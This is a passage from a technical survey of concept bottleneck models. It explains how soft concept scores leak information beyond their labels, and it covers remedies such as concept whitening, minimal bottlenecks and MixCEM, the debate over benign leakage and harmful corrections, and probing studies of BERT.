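To see why this happens without any incentive, consider the simplest kind of concept detector. It computes a weighted sum of the input's features and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The score is 0.5 on the boundary where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The concept label records only which side of this boundary an input should be on, but the score also reflects the input's distance from it, because $w \cdot x + b$ is proportional to that distance and the sigmoid preserves the order. Any property of the input that varies with this distance will therefore affect the score.

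One of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets makes this easy to follow. It has four clusters of points on a plane, and the concept is present in the upper two. Each half of the plane contains one cluster for each answer, so the concept label is useless for the task. Suppose the detector simply applies the sigmoid to a point's height. The centres of the clusters then have these scores:

| Height | Concept label | Concept score | Answer |
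|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The labels can't separate the first cluster from the second or the third from the fourth, but the scores can. In the actual experiment, where the points are scattered around these centres, accuracy was 85.6 per cent with soft scores and 49.5 per cent with rounded ones.

A deep network has a more complicated boundary, but Mahinpei and colleagues argue that its soft scores necessarily carry the same kind of information. In another of their artificial datasets, each point has two features and exactly one of three concepts. A label predictor given the true concepts was 74.5 per cent accurate. One given the concept predictor's scores reached 95.9 per cent, even though the concept predictor identified the right concept only 87 per cent of the time. They plotted the scores and found that the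 concept predictor had barely changed the arrangement of the points, so the label predictor could solve almost the original problem.

Applying a sigmoid to the scores distorted the arrangement more and lowered accuracy to 89.5 per cent. The concepts and their relation to the answer were the same in both versions. A bottleneck model's performance is therefore poor evidence of how relevant its concepts are to the task.

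### Concepts that mean nothing

If concept scores preserve the layout of the data, the concepts needn't mean anything at all. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by drawing random flat boundaries through the space of possible images and labelling each image according to the side it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They compared label predictors that received the true yes-or-no labels with label predictors that received a trained concept predictor's soft scores:

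| Random concepts | Accuracy from true labels | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99 per cent. As the number of concepts grew, the soft scores came closer to this figure, and the gap between scores and labels widened from 3 to 14 points.

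Each score gives an image's position along one direction, so enough scores nearly determine the image. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states a theoretical version of this result. If a network represents each image as $d$ numbers and flat boundaries separate the classes in that representation, the classes will, with high probability, remain separable using only the scores on a number of random concepts proportional to $d$.

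Rounding the concept scores may not solve the problem. In the column for true labels, a hundred meaningless yes-or-no concepts supported 78 per cent accuracy, so even a hard model can do well with concepts that explain nothing. This isn't leakage by the formula above, because the information is in the concept labels themselves. But hard scores can leak in the strict sense if the concept predictor's mistakes depend on the class. In the beak example, a predictor that wrongly reported no beak for every bird of species B would reveal the species in a single rounded score, although concept accuracy would drop to 50 per cent.

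### A missing concept and a spare unit

In the digit experiments, the concepts had nothing to do with the task. In practice, builders are more likely to have relevant concepts but lack a few others. Mahinpei and colleagues simulated this with three independent random numbers. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the answer is "yes" if at least two of the numbers are positive. The network's inputs are seven complicated functions of the numbers, not the numbers themselves.

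When the first two concepts agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the first two alone is 75 per cent. Performance can also be measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With two of the three concepts it should be 0.875, and a network trained on the true labels for those two got exactly that.

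A jointly trained bottleneck model with only two scores, both trained on concept labels, reached an AUC of 0.999. The scores matched their own concepts closely, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the third concept, which had no score of its own, with an AUC of about 0.75. Since the three concepts are independent, a score that carried only its own concept would have predicted the third with an AUC of 0.5. Someone reading the model's explanation would conclude that it had used two concepts, when it had used all three.

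One proposed remedy is to add a spare unit with no concept label, meant to hold the missing information. It didn't help much. The spare unit predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4, but results varied so widely between runs that Mahinpei and colleagues concluded it didn't consistently represent that concept. The average is hard to interpret because an AUC near 0 means that a unit tracks the concept almost perfectly, but in reverse. The two named scores are clearer evidence, since they still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

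Even when all three concepts had labels, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65. A complete concept set reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it.

### Concept whitening

If scores mix several concepts, another option is to make the network separate the concepts. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) proposed a module for this, which replaces one of the normalisation layers in an ordinary image network.

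The first step, whitening, shifts and rescales the layer's activity so that every dimension has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and no two dimensions are correlated. If $Z$ holds the activity for $n$ images, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^\top), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

The second step rotates the axes, which leaves the dimensions uncorrelated. For each concept $j$ there are $n_j$ example images, with activity $Z_{c_j}$, and the rotation $Q$ makes their average position along the axis $q_j$ as large as possible:

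$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\, q_j^\top \psi(Z_{c_j}) \mathbf{1} \qquad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I$$

Chen and colleagues report about the same accuracy as the original networks. They say the method shows what a network has learned at each layer but doesn't fully explain its computation. In an early layer, for example, the "airplane" axis picks out white or grey objects on a blue background. This shows that aligning an axis with a concept's examples doesn't make the axis represent that concept.

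Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on a network that decides whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". They chose a run that passed the purity checks Chen and colleagues had used, including low correlation between dimensions. A small network could still identify any of the three digits from any single dimension with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

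There are two reasons for this. First, each dimension in an image network is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, and the purity checks had reduced each grid to a single number. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $u$ and $u^2$ have zero correlation, yet $u$ determines $u^2$.

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates what this network could use, since its last layer received only an average from each grid. The weights of that layer are better evidence. The digits 1 and 2 matter equally to whether a digit is less than 4, but the weight was 0.874 for the "is a 1" dimension and 0.056 for the "is a 2" dimension. A reader would wrongly conclude that the network relied on detecting 1s and hardly at all on detecting 2s.

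### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective. In statistical terms, a score is sufficient for a concept if it holds all the information about that concept, and minimal if it holds nothing else. The concept loss encourages sufficiency by penalising scores from which the concept is hard to recover, but it doesn't penalise extra information. They point out that, in the worst case, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. For instance, the first digit of a spur score could indicate whether there is a spur, and the remaining digits could encode the x-ray.

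In the notation used so far, the score for concept $j$ is minimal if

$$I(\hat{c}_j; x \mid c_j) = 0$$

This means once we know whether the concept is present, the input gives no further information about the score. In the beak example the quantity is one bit, because the same label allows a score of 0.9 or 0.8 and the photograph determines which.

Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a third term to the loss, with weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that the builder chooses:

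$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(\hat{c}_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(\hat{c}_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the score for a particular input, and $q$ is a distribution that depends only on the concept label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. Almudévar and colleagues assume both are bell curves of fixed width, so the new term is, up to constants, the squared distance between the score's average value and a target. For yes-or-no concepts, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

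Training therefore pulls the score of every present concept towards the same value, whatever else is in the picture. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which masks small differences. If the average score were 3.0 for one species and 2.9 for another, a label predictor using the noisy scores could pick the right species only about 52 per cent of the time. The targets also solve a problem with corrections by giving users a definite value to enter when they mark a concept as present.

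To test the method, they left some known properties out of the concept set and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties for someone who already knew the true concepts. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with a minimal one at the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain synthetic images of simple objects, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

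| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, standard | Uncertainty removed, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In Shapes3D, the task is to name an object's shape, and the concepts are its colour and size. The standard model named every shape correctly from scores that were supposed to represent only colour and size. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 30 per cent, so about 70 points of the standard model's accuracy had come from information that the concept labels don't contain. Both models predicted every concept perfectly, so their concept accuracy is the same despite this difference.

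The standard models also kept information that did not help with the task. In Shapes3D, their concept scores reduced uncertainty about the object's orientation by about 21 per cent. This fits the boundary account, in which leakage can occur even when training does not reward it. The new penalty removed this information completely, even at its weakest setting.

The results on photographs are much weaker. For CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly changed the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when images vary a lot. The measure can also miss important information in the scores. At the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the scores removed only 2.5 per cent of the uncertainty about the withheld properties (the colours of the floor and walls), yet task accuracy was still 100 per cent, so the scores must still have carried the shape.

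Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the standard model's error. The minimal models with weak and medium penalties generally benefited most from corrections, although all the methods performed about equally on AwA2. Galliamov and colleagues propose a related penalty on all the information that the scores hold about the input, including information about the concepts. They mostly report equal or higher task accuracy. That may reflect better learning, but it is weaker evidence that the extra information has been removed, because removing useful information should reduce accuracy somewhat when the concepts are incomplete.

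Even a perfectly minimal score could depend on the wrong feature of the image. If the clinic's metal marker appeared in exactly the x-rays that show a bone spur, a score that depended only on the marker would be both sufficient and minimal for "bone spur".

### Reading the weights as reasons

Leakage changes what the weights in a linear label predictor mean, even though this kind of predictor seems to offer the most readable explanation. In the beak example, the weight of 100 correctly describes how the result changes with the score, but it doesn't show that having a beak is evidence for species A. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a model's score for "increase in tremors" might be an excellent predictor of Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease were barely correlated in the data.

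Margeloiu and colleagues estimated how much each concept contributed to predictions on the bird data and compared the results with those for an oracle that received the true labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 against the oracle and the joint model scored 0.24. The two models' agreement with each other was only 0.07. Leakage may not be the only cause of the low agreement, because many bird attributes occur together and a model can rely on one in place of another.

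Leakage doesn't always change which weights are largest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a leaky bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units. For each species, it shared on average 4.31 of its five largest weights with a model designed not to leak, about as many as two non-leaky models shared with each other. Without an extra training loss, the overlap fell to 2.01. But the leaky model was also far more accurate, at 73 per cent compared with 48, so the unlabelled units must have contributed a great deal that a list of the five largest weights leaves out.

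A practical check is to train a second label predictor on the true concept labels. If it does much worse than the one that uses the scores, the scores contain information that the concept names don't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating such a gap as a reason to revise the concepts. In their example, the only fruit that sells at a shop is acidic grapefruit and small apples, which make up about half of each fruit, so "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" are useless for predicting sales. An expert who worked out what the scores encoded could replace these concepts with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

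## The view that extra information is acceptable if corrections still work

Some researchers accept that concept scores carry extra information, known as leakage, but doubt that this is always a problem. They think a concept bottleneck model needs to predict accurately and to improve when someone corrects a concept, and that it can do both while leaking. Espinosa Zarlenga defends this view most directly in his 2026 position paper. He grants that leakage can do harm but thinks researchers should learn to control it rather than try to remove it all.

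### Why a strict bottleneck loses accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument starts with the fact that a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its concept set is incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it detects fur and stripes. He thinks most real concept sets are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a future task will need. Concepts generated by other AI models don't solve the problem, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

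This difficulty does not show up in the standard bird task, because each species has its own combination of the 112 labels, which makes the concept set complete by construction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested models with most of the labels missing. With all 112 concepts, a jointly trained bottleneck model was 71.0 per cent accurate, about the same as an unrestricted network. With a random quarter of the concepts, its accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent, while the unrestricted network stayed at about 71 per cent. On a dataset of animals, keeping only a tenth of the 85 concepts reduced accuracy from 87.5 to 76.3 per cent.

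Joint training lets some extra information through, so these figures understate how much accuracy a strict bottleneck loses. A builder with an incomplete concept set has to accept a less accurate model or let the missing information reach the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga chooses the second option because he thinks few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives.

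### Two vectors for each concept

The simplest way to pass extra information to the label predictor is a hybrid model, which adds a side channel of unlabelled units next to the concept scores. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reported that such models were accurate, but that correcting their concepts had little effect. The label predictor could rely on the unlabelled units instead of the scores.

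The paper proposes a different design, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. For concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the input, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for when the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for when it is absent. It also computes a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and passes a mixture to the label predictor:

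$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^-$$

Suppose that for one knee the "bone spur" vectors are $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and the model gives a spur a probability of 0.1. The mixture is $(-1.5, 1)$. If a radiologist sees a spur, she sets the probability to 1, and the label predictor receives $(3, 1)$.

For another knee, the "present" vector might be $(3, 4)$. After the radiologist confirms a spur in both knees, the label predictor still receives a different vector for each, and the second number still contains information about the x-ray. In an ordinary model, both scores would be exactly 1. A correction in a concept embedding model therefore changes the concept without erasing the other information in the vector.

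The user sees only the probabilities. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the explanation consists of 112 numbers, while the label predictor uses 1,792.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues teach the model to respond to corrections by simulating them during training, a method they call RandInt. Each time the model processes an example, each concept's predicted probability has a 25 per cent chance of being replaced by the true label. Concept embedding models trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections than those trained without it. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) objects that RandInt treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected and penalises a wrong answer the same after one correction as after twenty. It instead trains the model to choose which concepts should be corrected, and penalises mistakes more heavily after more corrections.

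Two results in the 2022 paper show how much information these vectors contain. The researchers trained a model with a quarter of the bird concepts and used its vectors to predict the other three quarters with 94.3 per cent accuracy. They also found that, among birds with white wings, the "white wings" vectors tended to group birds of the same species together. They present both results as signs that the model has learned meaningful representations, but a critic could cite them as signs of leakage, since a label for white wings doesn't identify the species.

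The researchers also simulated mistaken users by setting some concepts to the wrong value. A few such errors lowered the accuracy of concept embedding models only slightly, while ordinary models lost accuracy quickly. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the answer. This makes the model more tolerant of users' mistakes, but it also suggests that the answer depends less on whether the concept is present than the explanation implies.

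### Corrections on noisy photographs

Information that remains after a correction can also cause the model to make mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding black and white specks to test photographs and then correcting the concepts. They had in mind a poor x-ray that a radiologist can still read. She can supply the right concepts, so the model should recover.

With every concept corrected, an ordinary bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because each correction replaced a score with a fixed value and the noise could no longer affect the answer. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy photographs even after the same corrections. Its vectors still depended on the photograph, and the noise had pushed them outside the range the label predictor was trained on. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

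Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every input, and a residual part $r_i(x)$, which depends on the input. The model shrinks the residual part when it is unsure about the concept:

$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x)$$

The "absent" vector works in the same way. Here $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. If the model gives a bone spur a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is one bit and the residual part disappears. At 0.99, about 92 per cent of the residual part remains. The method relies on the observation that concept predictions become less certain when the input is noisy.

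The researchers propose that, after a correction, such a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. Of the methods that stay accurate with incomplete concepts, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy photographs, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on a dataset of faces. It didn't always regain the accuracy it had on clean photographs. The researchers add that it may fail when the expert can't make out the concept either and so can't correct it.

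The formula can also fail when an unfamiliar input leaves the model confident about its concepts, because the residual part stays in place and can still mislead the model. The clinic's metal marker from earlier might cause this, since a concept predictor that had learned to rely on the marker could be very confident in its prediction of a spur that wasn't there.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this research in his later position paper, along with the worry that leaky models learn misleading shortcuts. He calls such safety concerns legitimate but sets them aside as general problems of neural networks. That is fair for shortcuts, which affect every kind of network, but less convincing for leakage poisoning, because an ordinary bottleneck model recovered fully on the same noisy photographs.

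### Benign leakage

The position paper tries to say when leakage is harmless. Suppose we can split the representation of each concept into a part $\bar{c}_i$, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a residual $r_i$, which stays the same. Write $r$ for all the residuals together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "every concept except $i$". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

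$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(y; \bar{c}_i \mid r_i, \hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information in the input about the answer that the concept labels leave out. For example, if the concepts for a knee omit hardened bone, the residual must contain whatever the x-ray shows about hardening that is relevant to the grade.

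Localization means that the information a concept gives about the answer is in the part that a correction changes. Suppose the residual also recorded whether there was a bone spur. The spur score would then give the label predictor no information beyond what is in the residual, so the left-hand side would be zero. The label predictor could ignore the spur score, and correcting the score might not change the prediction.

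To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's error after every concept has been corrected. If $g(x \mid c)$ is the output of the concept predictor once the true labels $c$ have been put in, the loss is

$$L_{\text{int}} = \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)} \mid c^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

His proof that this works is short. With the usual loss for classification, the lowest average error that any label predictor can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

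$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, the information that the residual adds. That term can't exceed $I(y; x \mid c)$, because the residual is computed from the input. For example, if the concept labels leave two bits of uncertainty about a bird's species and the residual supplies 1.5, the lowest possible loss is half a bit.

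The proof assumes that a corrected representation consists of exactly the true concepts and the residual, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum. The proof doesn't establish localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization follows because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the true value of each concept keeps appearing in the same place, so it is easier for the label predictor to read it there than for the network to encode it again elsewhere. He supports this hypothesis with experiments.

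### Birds with 22 concepts

The main experiment uses the 22 bird concepts mentioned earlier, which come from 7 of the 28 groups of related attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga compares an independently trained model, which leaks very little, with a hybrid model that has 500 unlabelled units and the new loss.

The hybrid model was much more accurate than the strict model (73.3 per cent, compared with 47.6), although the two detected the named concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid model also responded to corrections, and after enough of them it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. This confirms that it was using information the concepts don't contain.

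Without the new loss, corrections had almost no effect on large hybrid models, on jointly trained models that pass on logits, or on concept embedding models trained without RandInt. Adding the loss made all of them respond to corrections, so corrections can work despite leakage. The pattern held on four other tasks, including one with 9 of the 85 animal concepts. On a dataset of scenes with only about 20 photographs per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75 per cent of the unlabelled units at random during training to stop the model from using them to memorise the examples.

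Corrections worked less well where they overwrote the extra information. On the task with nine animal concepts, a jointly trained model with one score per concept was at first more accurate than the strict model, but its accuracy dropped when corrections began. This resembles the beak example, in which setting the score to its true value removed the clue to the species.

The last comparison is of how the two models use their concepts. As described earlier, the hybrid model shared an average of 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which isn't significantly different. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

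The overlap suggests that the two models treat the named concepts similarly. But a weight alone doesn't measure how much a unit contributes to an answer, which also depends on how much the unit varies, and many units with small weights can have a large combined effect. In an invented example, a concept score between 0 and 1 with a weight of 2 can change the result by at most 2. If 500 unlabelled units each had a weight of only 0.1 and each rose by 1, together they would change it by 50, and none of them would appear among the five largest weights.

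### A correctable network with no concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network on the same task. He assigned one concept to each of 22 units near the end of the network and added only the loss for corrected concepts. To compute that loss, training repeatedly replaced the units' values with the true concept labels. There was no concept loss, so training never penalised the units for producing values that differed from those labels.

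The trained network responded to corrections. Its units also came to resemble their concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.937 for the hybrid model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had similarly found the year before that MixCEM remained highly correctable with the weight on its concept loss set to zero.

Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as support for his hypothesis, since the network learned to put each concept roughly where the corrections would go. The result also shows that corrections can work even when the units don't indicate their concepts as reliably as concept training was supposed to ensure. The network responds to a corrected "black wings" unit because it learned in training how to use the true label there. Without a correction, the unit's value is a much poorer guide to whether the wings are black, though the network still uses it. A user who saw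 only that corrections helped could easily believe that the network had been detecting black wings reliably.

### A correction that makes the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benign leakage protects users from corrections that backfire. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a revision of his own proposal.

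They define intervention harm as the increase in the model's average loss after a correction. If $R_S$ is the loss with the set of concepts $S$ corrected, and $R_\varnothing$ is the loss with none corrected, the harm is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

They prove that this harm can be as large as we like even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like. Their proof constructs an example, which we can restate in medical terms.

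Suppose a patient's risk score is 1 point for a bone spur plus 10 points for a second condition that isn't among the concepts. Each condition occurs in half of patients, independently of the other. The concept predictor is wrong about the spur 1 per cent of the time. The side channel records only whether the second condition matches the *predicted* spur, that is, whether both are present or both absent. The label predictor combines this with the predicted spur to work out whether the patient has the second condition.

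A patient with a spur but not the second condition has a true score of 1. If the concept predictor misses the spur, the side channel records a match, because the predicted spur and the second condition are both absent. The label predictor then outputs 0, the score for a patient with neither condition, which is one point too low.

A radiologist then corrects the spur to "present". The side channel still records a match, so the label predictor now counts the second condition as present too. The score becomes 11, off by ten points. Across all patients, correcting the spur raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

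This example meets both conditions for benign leakage. Localization holds exactly because the side channel alone contains no information about the spur. Sufficiency falls short by only about 0.08 bits out of one. We can make that shortfall arbitrarily small by making the concept predictor more accurate, and keep the harm large by giving the second condition more points.

In the theorem's construction, sufficiency holds exactly only if the concept predictor never makes a mistake, which would leave nothing to correct. The harm is unlimited only because the points for the second condition are unlimited. On a fixed scale, such as knee grades from 0 to 3, the average harm would shrink along with the error rate.

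The theorem also contradicts the position paper less than it might seem. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on how the label predictor uses the representation. His loss measures the error after correction, so it would heavily penalise the label predictor in this example. It therefore matters more in practice whether models trained with that loss still have harmful corrections.

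### Partial corrections on birds

The loss $L_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case in which the user has corrected every concept. A real user will probably check a few concepts and stop, so Verghese and colleagues measured what happens when only some have been corrected.

They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the 312 bird attributes and trained hybrid models on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In models trained without a loss term for corrections, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198, even though the corrections were accurate. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 reduced the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the model was still worse at some point than with no corrections.

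They propose a further loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. If $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example with the concepts in $S$ corrected, and $i$ is the next concept to correct, then

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

There are far too many possible sequences to check, so the training procedure samples a few corrections at a time. This loss can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by making its concept predictions worse. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent. Task accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent throughout.

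The 91.2 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. The largest rise averaged 0.0054, which typically lowers the probability the model gives to the right species by about half a per cent, for example from 0.800 to about 0.796. The further loss reduced the largest rise to 0.0004. But these are averages over the whole test set, so they can hide much worse predictions for a few photographs if corrections improve the predictions for most of the others.

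Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the answer unexplained. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor learns which concept scores and side-channel values normally occur together. A correction changes the score but leaves the side channel unchanged, which can produce a combination that was absent from the label predictor's training data. This pattern of harm is a problem for the defence of leakage, because incomplete concept sets are the reason for allowing leakage.

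They also state some limits of their method. It trains on corrections in random order, whereas a real user would choose what to check. Some of the sampled combinations of concepts are implausible, which alone may make them harmful. Sampling every order with equal probability may also miss the cases that matter most.

### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that people who say leakage makes a model uninterpretable rarely define "interpretable" in a testable way. By the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to corrections and label-predictor weights), he says, a well-trained leaky model does as well as a strict one or better. He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful. Even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete, so in his view we may as well use the leaky model, which is more accurate.

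Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness already partly meets the reasonable demand for a testable definition. An explanation of the hybrid model that lists 22 concepts implies that those concepts determined the answer. We can test this by holding the concept scores fixed, changing the 500 unlabelled units and seeing whether the predicted species changes. The model's advantage in accuracy suggests that the prediction would often change.

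The claim about strict models doesn't distinguish between explaining a bird's species and explaining the model's answer. A strict model with 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, because the concepts leave out some of the differences between species. It can still fully explain why it gave its answer, since nothing else reached the label predictor. When such a model confuses two species with the same 22 attributes, the explanation shows why. The hybrid model may tell those species apart, but the concepts it lists can't explain how, because they are the same for both.

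The accuracy gap roughly indicates how often this matters. The hybrid model was right and the strict model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Their concept scores were almost equally good, so the unlabelled units probably determined the hybrid model's answer in many of these cases.

For someone who mainly wants an accurate assistant that accepts corrections, the extra information may be acceptable, and Espinosa Zarlenga's results are a good argument for the hybrid model. But a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis rested on the bone spur needs to know how much of it came from other information. In a hybrid model with a linear label predictor, a builder could report this by adding up the contributions of the unlabelled units and showing the total beside the named concepts. A concept embedding model can't be divided this simply, because each concept's vector mixes the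 concept with any other information it carries.

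## The view that only causal tests show faithfulness

A network can hold information about a bone spur without using it to grade the knee. Many researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have met this problem often enough to want stricter evidence. They change one thing in the network or its input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. By that standard, neither accurate concept scores nor an improvement after corrections shows that a model used its concepts.

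### Information that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network must be using a concept if a probe can read it from the network's internal activity. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They trained the others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

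In the simplest network, a probe for tense was right 82.2 per cent of the time after training on the past tense alone and 82.4 per cent after training on mixed tenses, where guessing would give 50. The gap was at most two points in all four kinds of network tested. Much of the information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which came from earlier training on other text. When the embeddings started out random, probe accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent but was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

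They also built an artificial task in which a network compares the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's. They inserted the letter c at a random position in half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, which suggests that networks keep it when they have spare capacity.

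A probe's accuracy can also be misleading. *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains that a complex probe may learn to compute the property itself, so its accuracy can reflect the probe more than the network.

A concept bottleneck model has an advantage over an ordinary network, because its label predictor at least receives the concept scores. But the predictor may give the spur score a weight close to zero, or rely on a side channel instead. Like probe accuracy, concept accuracy measures how well a score matches a label, but not how the score affects the prediction.

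### Removing a property from a language model

One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete it and see what the model can no longer do. Jacovi and Goldberg, who gave the definition of faithfulness used so far, tried this with Elazar and Ravfogel in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020). They studied BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, found the directions in BERT's activity that the probe relied on, and removed the activity along them. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

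Removing any directions might hurt the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives some of their results.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
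| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing part of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points. The last row is harder to interpret, because removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much.

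BERT got 94 per cent right in these tests because the word was visible to it. With the word hidden, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was removed. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process these boundaries in an earlier part of the network than the one they altered.

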